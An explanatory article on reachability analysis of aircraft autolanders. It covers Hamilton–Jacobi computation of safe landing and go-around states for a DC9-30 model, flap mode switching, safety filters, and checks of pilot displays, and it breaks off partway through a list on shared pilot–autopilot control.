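# Alexandre Bayen's reachability analysis of aircraft autolanders and flight envelopes

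## The landing problem and the aircraft model

An autolander is the part of an airliner's autopilot that flies the final approach and touchdown. Between 2001 and 2007, Alexandre Bayen, Ian Mitchell, Meeko Oishi and Claire Tomlin studied a question that bears on autolander design: from which speeds, descent angles and heights can an aircraft still land safely? They wanted to prove the answer for every combination of the three, which engineers call verification. They used a verification method called reachability analysis, which works out where a system can or must end up from whole sets of starting conditions. In the 2007 paper *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues applied it to a simplified model of a DC9-30, a twin-engine jet airliner.

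The project began at Stanford, where Tomlin supervised the other three as doctoral students. Her laboratory studied hybrid systems, whose state changes continuously but which also switch between separate modes of operation. The work was also carried out at NASA's Ames Research Center, a few miles away. According to a profile by CITRIS, the University of California institute he now directs, Bayen was a visiting researcher at Ames from 2000 to 2003, received his Stanford doctorate in 2004, spent a year at a French defence laboratory, and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2005. Oishi's CV also lists a visiting post at Ames from 2000 to 2003.

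Bayen and Tomlin described a first landing model in a 2001 Stanford report. In 2002 the group worked with Asaf Degani of Ames on a study of cockpit displays, *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues), which was based on a larger jet. Most of the numerical methods came from Mitchell's 2002 dissertation, *Application of Level Set Methods to Control and Reachability Problems*, in which he credits his coauthors with the aircraft models.

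### A normal automatic landing

The approach starts about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) from the touchdown point, with the landing gear down and the flaps at their first high-lift setting. Around 5 nautical miles out, at about 1,600 ft, the autopilot captures the glide slope, a radio beam that rises from the runway at roughly 3°. The pilot then extends the flaps in steps, reaching full deflection by 1,000 ft. At about 50 ft the aircraft leaves the beam and flares, flattening its descent to touch down gently.

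*Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) describes how the pilot and autopilot share the work of landing. The autopilot controls the thrust and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), while the pilot controls the flaps and the landing gear. Bayen and colleagues remark that landing was one of the few parts of a flight that nobody had fully automated, and they attribute this to the flap lever.

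Flaps are panels on the rear edge of the wing. When they swing down, the wing produces more lift at the same angle of attack, so the aircraft can fly more slowly. Lift grows with the angle of attack only up to a limit, the stall angle. Beyond it, lift no longer follows the normal rule and the aircraft may become uncontrollable. Flaps lower the stall angle somewhat, so they move together with slats on the front edge of the wing, which raise it. On the DC9-30, the slats follow the flaps automatically. Each flap and slat setting has its own lift formula and limits, so the analysis treats each as a separate mode.

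### The equations of motion

Within a mode, three numbers make up the aircraft's state: its speed V, its flight-path angle γ (the angle between the direction of flight and the horizontal, negative in descent) and its altitude z. Bayen and colleagues treat the aircraft as a point of mass m on which four forces act, namely thrust T, lift L, drag D and weight mg. The thrust and the angle of attack α are the inputs, the quantities that the autopilot may choose. The state then changes according to

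dV/dt = (1/m) [T cos α − D(α, V) − mg sin γ]

dγ/dt = (1/(mV)) [T sin α + L(α, V) − mg cos γ]

dz/dt = V sin γ

The first line sums the forces along the direction of flight. The engines push in the direction of the nose, which points at an angle α above that direction, so only T cos α of the thrust adds to speed. Drag opposes the motion. The last term is the component of the weight along the path. Since γ is negative in descent, the minus sign makes this term positive, and the weight helps accelerate the aircraft.

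The second line does the same for the forces at right angles to the path. Lift and the remaining thrust bend the path upward, and weight bends it downward. Because these forces are divided by mV, a given force turns the path more slowly when the aircraft is flying faster. The third line follows from geometry. The model omits horizontal distance because Mitchell and his coauthors assume that the runway is long enough.

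Lift and drag both grow with the square of the speed:

L = ½ρSV² C_L and D = ½ρSV² C_D

Here ρ is the density of the air, S is the wing area, and the two coefficients C_L and C_D describe the shape and attitude of the wing. Below the stall angle the lift coefficient is a straight line in the angle of attack, C_L = h + 4.2α, with α in radians and h depending on the flap setting. The drag coefficient has a fixed part for the body of the aircraft and a part that grows with the square of the lift coefficient. With ρ = 1.225 kg/m³ and S = 112 m², the DC9-30 formulas become

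L = 68.6 C_L V² and D = (2.7 + 3.08 C_L²) V², both in newtons.

These two expressions explain much of the difficulty of landing. To flatten the descent, the autopilot must raise the angle of attack. Lift rises in proportion to C_L, but part of the drag rises with its square. The engines are at idle during descent and flare, modeled as a fifth of the maximum thrust of 160,000 N, so the aircraft loses speed as its path flattens.

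The lowest speed at which the wing can carry the aircraft follows from the lift formula. Set the greatest possible lift equal to the weight and solve for V:

V_stall = √(2mg / (ρS C_Lmax))

At full flaps h is 1.25 and the stall angle is 18°, or 0.314 radians, so C_Lmax is 1.25 + 4.2 × 0.314, about 2.57. The mass is 60,000 kg, which gives a weight of 588,000 N at g = 9.8 m/s². Dividing 588,000 by 68.6 × 2.57 gives about 3,335, and the square root is 57.75 m/s, the figure that Bayen and colleagues print. The same sum works for the other settings:

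| Flaps | Slats | h | Stall angle | C_Lmax | Stall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | retracted | 0.2 | 16° | 1.37 | 79.01 m/s |
| 25° | deflected | 0.8 | 20° | 2.27 | 61.50 m/s |
| 50° | deflected | 1.25 | 18° | 2.57 | 57.75 m/s |

Most of the drop in stall speed comes with the first step, when the slats also move. The second step lowers the stall speed by less than 4 m/s.

### The flight envelope

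The flight envelope of a mode, written W0, is the set of states that the rules and the aircraft's own limits allow. For descent and flare, it is a box bounded in speed and flight-path angle. Regulations set the maximum speed, which is 83 m/s in the DC9-30 study. The minimum is 1.3 times the stall speed, a safety margin that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends. At full flaps, the allowed speeds range from about 75 to 83 m/s.

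With flaps and slats retracted, 1.3 times the stall speed is nearly 103 m/s, well above the permitted maximum, so the box would be empty. The paper shows a nonempty box for that mode, so the computation must have used a lower minimum speed there, perhaps the stall speed itself.

The limits on descent angle come from the glide slope. An aircraft tracking a 3° beam with a tolerance of 0.7° may descend at up to 3.7°, and in the flare it may flatten out towards level flight but not climb. Bayen and colleagues use a single range for both phases, from the steepest permitted angle up to 0°, and list −3° as the steepest angle for the DC9-30 runs. They call their range conservative and mention a suggestion to widen it to −6°, the limit Oishi and colleagues used for the larger jet in 2002.

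At the ground one more condition applies. The vertical speed is V sin γ, and at z = 0 it must satisfy

V sin γ ≥ ż0

where ż0 is a negative constant, the fastest sink rate that the landing gear can take without damage. For the larger jet Oishi and colleagues put it at −1.829 m/s, or 6 ft per second. That number shows what the flare is for. An aircraft doing 75 m/s down a 3° slope sinks at 3.9 m/s, more than twice the limit, and covers the last 50 ft in about four seconds. Within that time it has to bring its descent angle down to 1.4° or less, without dropping below its minimum speed.

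### Why the envelope is not enough

An aircraft can satisfy all of these limits and still be unable to avoid violating one later. Bayen and colleagues give the example of an aircraft in a steep descent just above stall speed, which may be bound to either stall or descend too fast. Readers can check this by hand using the constants in their paper.

Suppose the aircraft has full flaps and idle thrust, flies at 58 m/s, just above the stall speed, and descends at the 3° limit. It needs an angle of attack of about 17° to keep its path from getting steeper. At that angle, drag is about 74,000 N, while thrust and gravity together supply about 61,000 N along the path. The aircraft therefore slows by roughly 0.2 m/s every second and falls below the stall speed in little more than one second. If the autopilot lowers the angle of attack to save speed, lift no longer supports the weight and the path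 immediately steepens past 3°.

Raising the speed floor to 1.3 times the stall speed changes where the problem occurs but does not remove it. At 75 m/s with full flaps, drag is about 42,000 N even at zero angle of attack, the lowest angle the 2007 paper considers, while idle thrust is 32,000 N. Gravity makes up the difference only if the descent is steeper than about 1°, so an aircraft at the speed floor on a shallower path immediately slows below the floor, whatever angle of attack the autopilot uses.

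It is therefore useful to know the states from which some choice of inputs keeps the aircraft inside the envelope all the way down and meets the touchdown condition. These states form the controllable set, written W, which is the largest part of W0 with that property. Bayen and colleagues warn that "controllable" has a different standard meaning in control engineering; other authors call such a set viable or controlled invariant. From a state in W0 but outside W, the aircraft will break a limit whatever the pilot or autopilot does, even though every instrument may still show a permitted value.

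Simulation is the usual way to explore such a boundary. Each run starts from a chosen state and uses the equations to compute what the aircraft does under a chosen controller. Mitchell says the main drawback is that each run checks only one trajectory. A hundred values each of speed, angle and altitude make a million starting points, and he points out that even a few million runs might miss an isolated but important unsafe case. Monte Carlo studies, which run many simulations from different starting points, have the same drawback because they give no information about the states between the ones tested.

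A run that ends in a safe landing shows that its starting state lies in W, at least within the model, because it provides a control that works. But a state may still lie in W even if a run from it ends badly, since a different sequence of thrust and angle of attack might have saved the aircraft. Showing that a state lies outside W requires ruling out every possible sequence, and there are infinitely many.

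W cannot be derived by hand because the equations of motion are nonlinear. Bayen and colleagues instead compute it numerically, for all states at once, by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The solution of this partial differential equation identifies the states from which no control can keep the aircraft safe.

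## How the set of safe states is computed

The computation runs backward in time. It starts with the states that already break a limit and adds those from which the aircraft cannot avoid breaking one within a second, then within two seconds, and so on. When there are no more states to add, the rest of the envelope is the controllable set W.

### Describing the unsafe region

A computer cannot list the infinitely many states outside the flight envelope W0, so Bayen and colleagues describe them with a function. They choose a J0 that is positive inside the envelope and zero or negative everywhere else. For the full-flap descent, one suitable choice is

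J0(V, γ, z) = min(V − 75, 83 − V, γ + 3, −γ)

with V in m/s and γ in degrees. At 77 m/s and −2° the four terms are 2, 6, 1 and 2, so J0 is 1. At 74 m/s the first term is −1, and the state lies outside. The touchdown condition adds another piece to the unsafe region, namely the states at ground level with too high a sink rate.

Only the sign of J0 matters for the theory. In practice, *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) uses functions whose value is roughly the distance to the boundary, and builds complicated regions from simple ones with minimum and maximum operations, as in the formula above. The region may have any shape. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this flexibility with faster methods that rely on polytopes or ellipsoids.

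### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

The next step turns J0 into a function J(x, t) that also takes account of the future. Here x stands for the whole state (V, γ, z). The time t starts at 0 and runs backward, so J(x, −10) describes what can happen to an aircraft in state x over the following ten seconds. Bayen and colleagues obtain J by solving

D_t J(x, t) + min(0, H(x, D_x J(x, t))) = 0, with J(x, ) = J0(x) at t = 0,

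where

H(x, p) = max over u of p · f(x, u).

D_t J is the rate at which J changes with t at a fixed state. D_x J, or p for short, is the gradient of J. It consists of three slopes p1, p2 and p3, one each for speed, angle and altitude. The inputs u are thrust and angle of attack, and f(x, u) stands for the right-hand sides of the three equations of motion. The product p · f(x, u) is therefore

p1 dV/dt + p2 dγ/dt + p3 dz/dt,

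which is the rate at which J rises or falls along the flight path while the autopilot applies u. The autopilot should keep away from the region where J is zero or negative, so it takes the input that makes J rise fastest or fall slowest. H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate it achieves. Where H is negative, even the best input cannot stop J from falling.

Suppose that speed is the only variable, the speed floor is 75 m/s, J0 = V − 75, and the autopilot can at best limit the loss of speed to 0.2 m/s every second. Then p = 1 and H = −0.2, so J drops by 0.2 for each second the computation goes back in time. After ten seconds, J = V − 77, and the unsafe region reaches up to 77 m/s. An aircraft at 76 m/s is now in that region because it will have slowed to 74 m/s, below the floor, ten seconds later.

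Suppose instead that the autopilot can gain 0.3 m/s every second, so that H = 0.3. Without the minimum in the equation, J would become V − 72 after ten seconds. An aircraft at 73 m/s would then count as safe because it would end up above the floor, even though it starts below it. The term min(0, H) replaces the positive rate with zero, so J stays at V − 75 and any state that was already unsafe stays unsafe.

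J never rises as the computation goes back in time, so the unsafe region never shrinks. J(x, −τ) is the lowest value of J0 that the aircraft will reach in the next τ seconds from state x if the autopilot flies to keep that lowest value as high as possible.

The unsafe region usually stops growing. In the full-flap mode of the DC9-30, it stops after about 15 seconds of simulated time, so an aircraft that can stay within its limits for 15 seconds can stay within them all the way down. Bayen and colleagues take the complement of the final unsafe region as W.

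### The theorem behind the equation

It is not obvious that the states with J ≤ 0 are exactly the doomed ones. The proof comes from Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They treat a more general problem with two players, in which player I steers the system away from a target set and player II steers it towards the target. Player II can stand for a hostile aircraft, a disturbance or an uncertain number in the model. The Hamiltonian becomes

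H(x, p) = max over a of min over b of p · f(x, a, b),

where a is player I's input and b is player II's. According to the theorem, the states where the solution at time −τ is zero or negative are those from which player II can force the system into the target within τ seconds, whatever player I does. The theorem requires bounded inputs, a target set that includes its own boundary, and equations of motion regular enough that each choice of inputs produces a single trajectory. Player II gets a small advantage in information: it may react at once to player I's current input, though it cannot foresee later ones. The landing problem has no player II.

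The proof builds on an older result about games in which only the final position counts. That result does not apply directly, because player I could drive the system into the target and out again before time runs out. Mitchell and colleagues therefore give player II an extra input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies f. At 1 the system moves normally, and at 0 it stands still, so player II can freeze it as soon as it enters the target. Freezing cannot produce a false capture, because the slowed system visits only states that the original system would have visited.

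The minimum in the equation comes from this extra input. The Hamiltonian of the new game contains H multiplied by the freezing number. Player II minimizes this product by choosing 1 when H is negative and 0 when H is positive, which gives min(0, H).

The published proof contains a circular step in the half that shows that every state with J ≤ 0 cannot avoid the unsafe set. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, credits André Platzer with finding the error. He writes that the version in his 2002 dissertation works, with a slightly weaker claim that contains a strict inequality. The error matters little for landing because safety depends on the other half, which shows that a state with J > 0 can avoid the unsafe set and does not use the faulty step. John Lygeros also published a separate proof of the one-player version in 2004.

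### Kinks and viscosity solutions

J usually has kinks, places where its slope changes abruptly. The gradient does not exist at a kink, so the equation cannot hold there in the ordinary sense, and the theorem therefore refers to a particular kind of solution. The box function above has kinks from the start, wherever the nearest limit switches from speed to angle. Others form during the computation even if J0 is smooth. Mitchell explains that they appear where trajectories collide.

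If the equation has to hold only where the gradient exists, it has too many solutions. For example, the equation |dJ/dx| = 1 can be posed between x = −1 and x = 1, with J = 0 at both ends. The tent-shaped function 1 − |x| satisfies it everywhere except at the peak. The same tent upside down, and any other zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that begins and ends at zero, also satisfy it except at corners, but only the upright tent gives the distance to the nearer end.

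Mathematicians can find the right function by adding a small smoothing term to the equation, which acts like viscosity in a fluid. The term rounds off the corners and leaves one smooth solution. As the term shrinks to zero, that solution approaches the upright tent, which is the viscosity solution. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the idea in 1983, and Bayen and colleagues credit it for the validity of their safety proof. They write that earlier methods could at best certify single trajectories.

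### Solving the equation on a grid

A level set method stores the value of J at the nodes of a fixed grid over speed, angle and altitude, and updates these values in small steps backward in time. The program in Mitchell's 2004 report estimates each slope twice, from the neighbors on the left and from those on the right. Near a kink in J the two estimates disagree, and an estimate that reaches across the kink creates false ripples. His most accurate scheme uses three neighbors on each side and, near kinks, gives more weight to the combination with the least rippling. The program also adds a little artificial smoothing when it computes H. Too much smoothing rounds off the sharp corners of the set, but too little makes the computation unstable.

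The boundary J = 0 generally falls between grid nodes. Since J is continuous, the program can interpolate to locate the boundary more finely than the grid spacing. Viability methods, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed for the same problem, locate the boundary only to the nearest grid cell.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on a pursuit game with a known answer. Two vehicles move in two dimensions at the same fixed speed, and each has a limited turning rate. The pursuer tries to come within a set distance of the evader, which tries to prevent this. Three numbers describe the state, two for the relative position and one for the relative heading. Merz had worked out the best trajectories in 1972 with the pursuer at the center of the coordinates, and Mitchell later redid the analysis with the evader at the center. The resulting formulas give points on the true boundary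 to almost the full precision of the computer.

The test used about 240,000 such points. J should be zero at each of them, and because its value is close to a distance, any deviation from zero approximates the distance between the computed and true boundaries. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell. On finer grids, the average error shrank faster than the grid spacing, while the maximum shrank almost in proportion to it. According to Mitchell, the largest errors often occur at sharp edges, because no scheme of this kind is accurate right beside a kink. The game is a demanding test of the code because it has as many state variables as the landing model and its unsafe set has a sharp edge, but it does not test the aircraft equations.

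### The control law and the safety filter

The same solution also provides a way to fly. At any state, the gradient p of J determines the best input:

u*(x, p) = the u that maximizes p · f(x, u).

If several inputs tie for the maximum, any of them can be used. This rule protects the aircraft because, once J has stopped changing, D_t J is zero, so min(0, H) is also zero and H cannot be negative. At the boundary of W, u* therefore keeps J from falling, and the aircraft either moves along the boundary or turns back inside.

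Deeper inside W the autopilot does not need u*. Bayen and colleagues propose to leave the flying there to conventional controllers, which engineers can tune for performance or passenger comfort, and to impose u* only when the state comes close to the boundary. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, a 2026 paper on such filters, puts the rule in a formula. With J for the converged solution, it reads

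u = the normal controller's input if J(x) > 0, and u = u* if J(x) = 0.

An autopilot that applied u* everywhere would be needlessly cautious. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes this controller as never letting the safety margin decrease, even far from danger. In *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, Mitchell (2007) illustrates the filter with the pursuit game. The evader wants to head east, and the filter changes the evader's turn as needed to keep the pursuer out of the unsafe set.

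The filter needs a gradient on the safe side of the boundary. Mitchell and colleagues count this gradient as an advantage over a related method that computes the shortest time to reach the unsafe set. That time is the same at every safe state, so it gives the filter no guidance until the aircraft can no longer avoid the unsafe set.

### Six candidates for the best input

The program must evaluate H at every node and time step, and each evaluation requires a search for the best pair of thrust and angle of attack. In general, the search must cover the full range of both, because the function may have several peaks. Testing a hundred values of each input would take 10,000 trials per node per step, which Bayen and colleagues reduce to six.

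Only part of p · f depends on the inputs:

q = (p1/m) [T cos α − D(α, V)] + (p2/(mV)) [T sin α + L(α, V)]

For a fixed angle of attack, q varies linearly with the thrust T, so the best thrust is either zero or the maximum, T_max. At each thrust, the best angle of attack may be at either end of its range, 0 or the stall angle α_max, which gives four candidates.

The other two lie between the ends. At zero thrust only lift and drag remain. Lift is linear in α and drag is quadratic, so q is a parabola. If p1 is positive, meaning that more speed would make the aircraft safer, the parabola has a peak. The DC9-30 formulas put it at

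α1 = (1/4.2) [11.1 p2/(V p1) − h]

in radians, where h is the lift constant of the flap setting. The ratio p2/p1 compares the value of a flatter path with the value of speed. The more a flatter path is worth, the higher the best angle of attack.

At full thrust the condition for a peak mixes sines and cosines of α with α itself, so the program has to solve it numerically. The solution, α2, is needed only when p1 and p2 are both positive. The complete list of candidates, written as (α, T), is

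(0, 0), (0, T_max), (α_max, 0), (α_max, T_max), (α1, 0) and (α2, T_max).

The proposition in the main text of the 2007 paper pairs α1 with full thrust, but this appears to be a misprint, since the appendix derives α1 at zero thrust. If α1 or α2 falls outside the permitted range, it is excluded. When the thrust is at idle, as in descent and flare, only the angle of attack remains to be chosen.

### Switching between flap settings

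The analysis so far covers a single mode, but a state that is safe at one flap setting may be unsafe at the next. Bayen and colleagues work backward through the flap sequence, starting with full flaps, the last mode of the landing, because it has no further switch. For each earlier mode, they already have W_next, the controllable set of the mode that follows.

While the flaps are moving, the pilot cannot control the switch to the next mode, which happens automatically after a fixed time t_f. The aircraft must stay within the limits until t_f and must then be inside W_next, not merely inside the next mode's envelope. To compute the safe set, Bayen and colleagues treat everything outside the overlap of W0 and W_next as unsafe and run the equation backward in time by only t_f.

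As printed, this procedure is stricter than the two conditions. Because of the term min(0, H), any time spent in the unsafe region counts, so the aircraft must be inside W_next during the whole flap movement, not just at the end. The computed set may omit some safe states, but it contains no unsafe ones.

In the remaining modes the pilot chooses when to switch, and this freedom makes more states safe. The aircraft may be able to stay inside the current envelope without switching. If it cannot, it is still safe provided that it can reach a point where switching is safe before it breaks a limit. Those points form an escape set A, the overlap of W_next and W0. Bayen and colleagues describe A by a function J_A that is zero or negative on it, and they solve the usual equation under the extra constraint

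J(x, t) ≥ −J_A(x) for all t.

Inside A the right-hand side is positive, so J cannot fall to zero there, and the growing unsafe region stops at the edge of A. Outside A the right-hand side is negative, so the constraint alone does not make a state safe, but J can stay positive if the autopilot can steer the aircraft from that state into A in time. Engineers call this a reach–avoid computation because it finds the states from which the aircraft can reach one set while avoiding another.

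*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) gives a more recent form of the reach–avoid equation:

max{ min{ D_t V + H, ℓ − V }, g − V } = 0

Here V is the solution, not the speed, ℓ corresponds to J0, and g corresponds to −J_A. The inner minimum keeps V from rising above ℓ, and the outer maximum keeps it from falling below g.

During a normal landing, the flaps extend and never retract, so the computation can work backward one mode at a time. If modes can follow one another in a loop, there is no last mode to start from, and the computation has to handle them together. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) does this by giving each mode a value function and updating it with the best outcome among all the switches available from that mode.

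## What the landing and go-around analyses found

### Landing with fixed flaps and with flap changes

Bayen and colleagues modeled the DC9-30 landing with five modes. In three of them the flaps are fixed at 0°, 25° or 50°, and in the other two they move between these settings. Each transition takes 10 seconds, roughly the time a DC9-30 needs to move its flaps through half their range. During a transition, the model uses the average of the two settings' lift constants and the smaller of their stall angles. This gives stall speeds of 71.58 m/s between 0° and 25° and 60.46 m/s between 25° and 50°. The thrust stays at idle.

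A minimum speed of 1.3 times the stall speed would exceed the maximum speed both with a clean wing (flaps and slats retracted) and in the transition to 25°, where it would be 93 m/s. The published safe landings from a clean wing pass through this transition, so the minimum used there must also be lower. If the minimum in both modes is the stall speed itself, the published clean-wing results rule out a stall but don't include the recommended margin.

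If the flaps stay fixed for the whole descent, the controllable set for a clean wing reaches only a few meters above the ground. From any greater height, the aircraft cannot land without breaking a limit. The sets for 25° and 50° of flap extend higher but still leave out parts of the envelope.

Bayen and colleagues give three reasons for the losses. An aircraft close to the minimum speed stalls almost at once. An aircraft close to the steepest permitted angle cannot keep its path from steepening past the limit. An aircraft on a steep path near the ground touches down too hard because it has too little height left to slow its descent.

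Letting the pilot extend the flaps enlarges the controllable set most for the clean wing, whose set then reaches the top of the computed region. The set for 25° flaps grows only slightly, because extending them to 50° takes 10 seconds and the aircraft may break a limit before they finish moving. On a 3° path at 80 m/s, the aircraft descends about 42 m in that time.

In both modes, every safe state allowed an immediate switch to the next flap setting, so a pilot in a safe state never has to wait to move the flap lever. Bayen and colleagues warn that this may not be true in general. They suggest that autopilot designers could compute which states allow a safe switch and use them to decide when a flap change may begin.

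### How much height a pull-up needs

The paper does not give the height an aircraft needs to slow its descent in time, but its constants allow a rough calculation. An aircraft with full flaps and idle thrust, flying at 80 m/s on a 3° descent, sinks at 80 × sin 3°, or 4.19 m/s. The calculation assumes that its landing gear can withstand a sink rate of 1.829 m/s, the limit for the larger jet in the 2002 study.

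The model allows the autopilot to jump straight to the stall angle of 18°, where the lift coefficient is 2.57. Lift is then 68.6 × 2.57 × 80², about 1,128,000 N, nearly twice the weight of 588,000 N. With a small contribution from the engines, the aircraft accelerates upward at about 9.2 m/s². The height it loses before the sink rate falls to the limit is

(4.19² − 1.829²) / (2 × 9.2) ≈ 0.8 m.

At 60 m/s the aircraft starts with a lower sink rate, 3.14 m/s, yet it needs far more height to pull up. Its maximum lift is only 8% more than its weight, so the upward acceleration is less than 1 m/s². The pull-up takes about 3.4 m of height at constant speed and 3.8 m if the calculation includes the aircraft's loss of speed.

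The 1.3 margin would rule out 60 m/s. It sets a minimum of 75 m/s with full flaps, and at that speed the pull-up takes about 0.9 m, hardly more than at 80 m/s. Most of the benefit of extra speed therefore comes in the first few meters per second above stall speed.

### Adding the angle of attack to the state

An aircraft's angle of attack cannot jump to 18°. The pilot moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail, and these have to rotate the whole aircraft before the angle changes. Bayen and colleagues therefore also tried a model in which the angle can change by at most 0.35 radians (20°) per second.

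In the example at 80 m/s, the wing carries the weight at an angle of attack of about 1.2°. If the angle rises from there at the maximum rate, the sink rate takes about 0.66 seconds to fall to the limit. By then the angle of attack has reached 14°, and the aircraft has lost about 2.2 m, nearly three times as much height as with the jump.

The new model has four state variables, V, γ, z and α. It keeps the three equations of motion and adds

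dα/dt = u, with u between −0.35 and 0.35 rad/s.

The autopilot now chooses u instead of α. This makes the best input easier to find, because u appears in the Hamiltonian only in the term p4 u, where p4 is the slope of J in the direction of α. The best choice is to change the angle of attack as fast as possible, raising it if p4 is positive and lowering it if p4 is negative. The model is still a simplification, because real controls act on the angular acceleration, which would require a fifth variable.

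Because the set is four-dimensional, Bayen and colleagues show three-dimensional slices of it for full flaps. The slices at angles of attack of 1° and 17° do not reach the ground, but the aircraft can land at angles between these. At 1°, the wing carries the weight only above about 80 m/s, and at lower speeds the path soon becomes too steep. At 17°, a slow aircraft stalls, and a fast one has so much lift that it starts to climb.

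Other slices, each taken at a fixed altitude, get smaller closer to the ground because less time remains to correct a bad approach. At 2 m, the set no longer includes very small or very large angles of attack.

According to Bayen and colleagues, each slice of the four-dimensional set at a fixed angle of attack would fit inside the corresponding three-dimensional set, because a rate limit restricts what the autopilot can do. Their published plots are a poor test of this because some of the difference between them comes from thrust. The four-dimensional run uses 70% of maximum thrust, three and a half times the idle thrust of a normal descent.

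### A safe landing without a safe go-around

Until touchdown, the pilot or air traffic control may call off the landing, for example because of debris on the runway or a sudden change in the wind. The pilot then starts a go-around by pressing the take-off/go-around (TOGA) lever. In their 2002 study, Oishi, Degani and colleagues analyzed both landing and go-around for a jet with more than three times the mass of the DC9-30.

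Their model starts in the flare, with the flaps at the setting called Flaps-30 and the engines at idle. When the pilot presses the lever, the flaps go to Flaps-20 and the engines to maximum thrust. Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilot raises the landing gear, and the autopilot may reduce the thrust. At a set altitude the aircraft levels off. Each of these modes has its own limits:

| Mode | Speed (m/s) | Flight-path angle | Angle of attack |
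|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | 55.57 to 87.46 | −6° to 0° | −9° to 15° |
| Go-around, maximum thrust | 63.79 to 97.74 | −6° to 0° | −8° to 12° |
| Go-around, gear up | 63.79 to 97.74 | 0° to 13.3° | −8° to 12° |
| Altitude hold | 63.79 to 97.74 | −0.7° to 0.7° | −8° to 12° |

At touchdown the nose must point no more than 12.9° above the horizontal, or the tail may strike the runway. The DC9-30 analysis has no such condition. In the pull-up at 80 m/s with an instant jump to 18°, the nose would point almost 17° up when the sink rate reached the limit.

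Because nobody can guarantee what the pilot will do, Oishi and colleagues split the model at the point where the pilot moves the lever. They computed one controllable set for the landing and another for the go-around. From states in both sets, the aircraft can safely land or go around. They also found states from which it can land but cannot go around without breaking a limit.

In the table, an aircraft in the flare at 60 m/s is within its limits, but if the pilot presses the lever and the flaps go to Flaps-20, it is immediately almost 4 m/s too slow. The flap change cuts the lift coefficient at zero angle of attack from 0.82 to 0.42, just when the aircraft needs to climb.

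In the 2008 version of the work, Oishi and colleagues point out that the aircraft has to pass through states outside the overlap to complete a landing. The pilot therefore needs to know when a safe go-around is no longer available.

The 2008 model also accounts for more of the ways pilots carry out a go-around in practice. Standard procedure is to change the flaps when the go-around starts, but a pilot may do it later, and may raise the landing gear before or after the aircraft begins to climb. These options make a safe go-around possible from a considerably larger region, because the aircraft can gain speed at Flaps-30 before the flaps retract. The computation covers only the first 20 m above the ground, so the result depends on the assumption that an aircraft that climbs past this height within its limits can also reach the altitude-hold mode.

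### Checking the pilot's display

Pilots have sometimes lost track of which mode their autopilot was in. Oishi and colleagues cite a 1994 Airbus A330 test flight in Toulouse, in which confusing displays contributed to a stall during a go-around and all seven people on board died. Designers usually look for such problems in simulators. The 2002 study instead offers a mathematical test of whether a display gives the pilot enough information for a safe landing or go-around.

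The 2008 paper introduces the idea with a car approaching a traffic light as it turns yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the brakes can slow the car by 4 m/s each second, and the intersection is 10 m long. At the speed limit of 24 m/s, the car needs 108 m to stop, but it can clear the intersection before the light turns red only if it is within 86 m. Between these distances, the driver will run the red light whatever they do.

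Oishi and colleagues compute the combinations of speed and distance from which braking works and those from which driving on works. These two sets divide all combinations into four regions: both actions work, only braking works, only driving on works, or neither does. Each region becomes one state of a small discrete model. A dashboard device only has to show the driver which region the car is in, not the exact speed and distance.

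In 2002 the group divided the states in each mode of the aircraft model by whether they lay inside, on the edge of or outside the landing set, and did the same for the go-around set. Three possibilities for each set give nine regions per mode. The safety controller keeps the aircraft from leaving a controllable set during automatic transitions, so in the discrete model only a mode switch by the pilot can take the aircraft from a safe region to an unsafe one.

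The display is a discrete model too. Its states are the indications that the pilot can see, and its transitions are the changes from one indication to another. Oishi and colleagues compare the two models with a method that Degani and Michael Heymann had developed. They start both models together and follow every possible sequence of events, after sorting the states of each model into classes such as "unsafe". The comparison can uncover three kinds of fault:

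- In an error state, the aircraft and the display are in different classes, for example because the aircraft is in an unsafe region while the display indicates a normal climb.
- In a blocking state, the aircraft model can make a transition for which the display has no counterpart.
- In an augmented state, the display indicates a transition that the aircraft model cannot make.

A display with only one indication for the whole flare would fail this test. The same lever press would lead to a safe climb from some states and an unsafe one from others, and the pilot could not tell which to expect.

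The fuller 2008 go-around model produces a discrete model with 111 states, far too many for a pilot to follow. Oishi and colleagues merged states the pilot does not need to tell apart and proposed a display based on the result. The display shows the recommended action in each mode and strikes through actions that would make the aircraft unsafe. They also ran tests in a commercial aircraft simulator and report that their method had correctly predicted problems between pilot and automation. Their account is two sentences long and gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence for how well the method works in the cockpit.

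### When pilot and autopilot share the controls

In all of this work, the pilot only selects modes and the autopilot flies within them. Matni and Oishi dropped this assumption in their 2008 paper, *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, to cover accidents such as the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. The crew had accidentally triggered a go-around and did not realize it. They used the elevators to push the nose down and continue the landing, while the autopilot turned the horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface in front of the elevators, to push the nose up. When the crew gave up the landing and pulled up, both surfaces pushed the nose up, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

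The most cautious approach would be to treat the pilot as an opponent, like player II in the pursuit game. But a pilot who might start a go-around at any moment could make every landing unsafe, and Matni and Oishi remark that the analysis would then advise the aircraft never to land. They instead ran the computation three times with different assumptions about the pilot's use of the elevators:

- A state is safe if the aircraft stays within its limits even when the pilot works against it, using up to a quarter of the full range of commands.
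- It is marginally safe if the aircraft stays within its limits when the pilot gives no command.
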